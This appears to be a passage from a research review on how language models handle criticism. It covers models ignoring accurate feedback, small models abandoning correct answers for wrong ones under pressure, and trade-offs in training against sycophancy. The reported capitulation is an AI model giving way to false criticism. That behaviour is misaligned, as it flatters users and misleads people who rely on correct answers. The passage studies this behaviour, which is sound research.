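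Jiang and colleagues then classified the problems that two versions of Claude 3.7 still had not solved. In 63% to 100% of these failures, depending on the test, the model received clear and accurate feedback but did not use it. Most of the rest came from faults in the feedback. Neither overconfidence nor familiarity with the topic explained why the models failed to use good feedback. Making the model avoid its earlier wrong answers helped, but not enough to close the gap.

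Some of what they call resistance may be an inability to find a better answer. This would also explain how models can give in to false criticism yet fail to benefit from true criticism, since dropping an answer takes only a willingness to change, while correcting it also takes skill. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), two small models abandoned about 42% of their correct answers for wrong ones under pressure, but under the same pressure they corrected only 12.5% and 14% of their wrong answers.

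The two rates may be closer in larger models. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) found that they became about equal in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Even with equal rates, the recovery–disruption formula implies that pressure helps only a model that is wrong more than half the time.

Training a model to keep its answer when criticized is only a partial remedy. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that such training can also make the model less likely to change its answer when given real evidence. A useful test of the training would include false critiques of good drafts and accurate critiques of bad ones.

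Hong and colleagues do not report giving the PNLC agent false forecasts. Shuffling the scores among the futures would test the risk of false forecasts as well as the value of the forecasts. A sharp fall in donations would suggest that a critic with a consistent bias could do real harm.
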